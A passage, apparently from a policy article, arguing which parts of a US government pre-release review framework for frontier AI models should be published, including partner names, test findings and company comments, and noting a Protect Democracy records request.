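| Offices that conduct the review, and who decides | No | Publish the list |
| Rules for choosing trusted partners | Very little | Publish them and take comments |
| Names of partners with an unreleased model | Yes | Publish numbers by industry, then names after the model's general release |
| Security rules for holding a model | In part | Publish the aims and withhold the details |
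| Models reviewed, with dates | No, once they are on sale | Publish at launch |
| Test findings | In part | Publish a summary after the developer fixes the flaws |
| Companies' comments on the draft | Rarely | Publish them without technical secrets |

The partners' names are the hardest item to justify publishing. Hackers could use a list to see which organisations had a powerful new tool, and the government says it drew the names from the laboratories' confidential customer lists. The danger from hackers shrinks once anyone can buy the model, so waiting until then to publish the names would avoid most of it. Some customers might still want privacy, and officials could let them decline early access. Publishing which models officials have reviewed is easier to defend, since Altman has said publicly that OpenAI submitted Astra and called the process "productive".

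Secrecy also makes the review less effective. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reported that firms left out of the briefings might not volunteer their models because they knew too little about the terms. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) noted that America's allies also lacked details about the framework.

Publishing the framework might, as officials could object, invite lawsuits claiming that it is a licensing scheme in disguise, but a court is the right place to decide that claim. Publishing the framework alone would also leave a large gap, because it would not show what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google asked officials to change. Even a complete victory in court would not give Protect Democracy that information. It narrowed its request to the framework's text, its legal basis, the trusted partners and the terms of the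 Treasury's clearinghouse for software flaws, and did not ask for the companies' comments.
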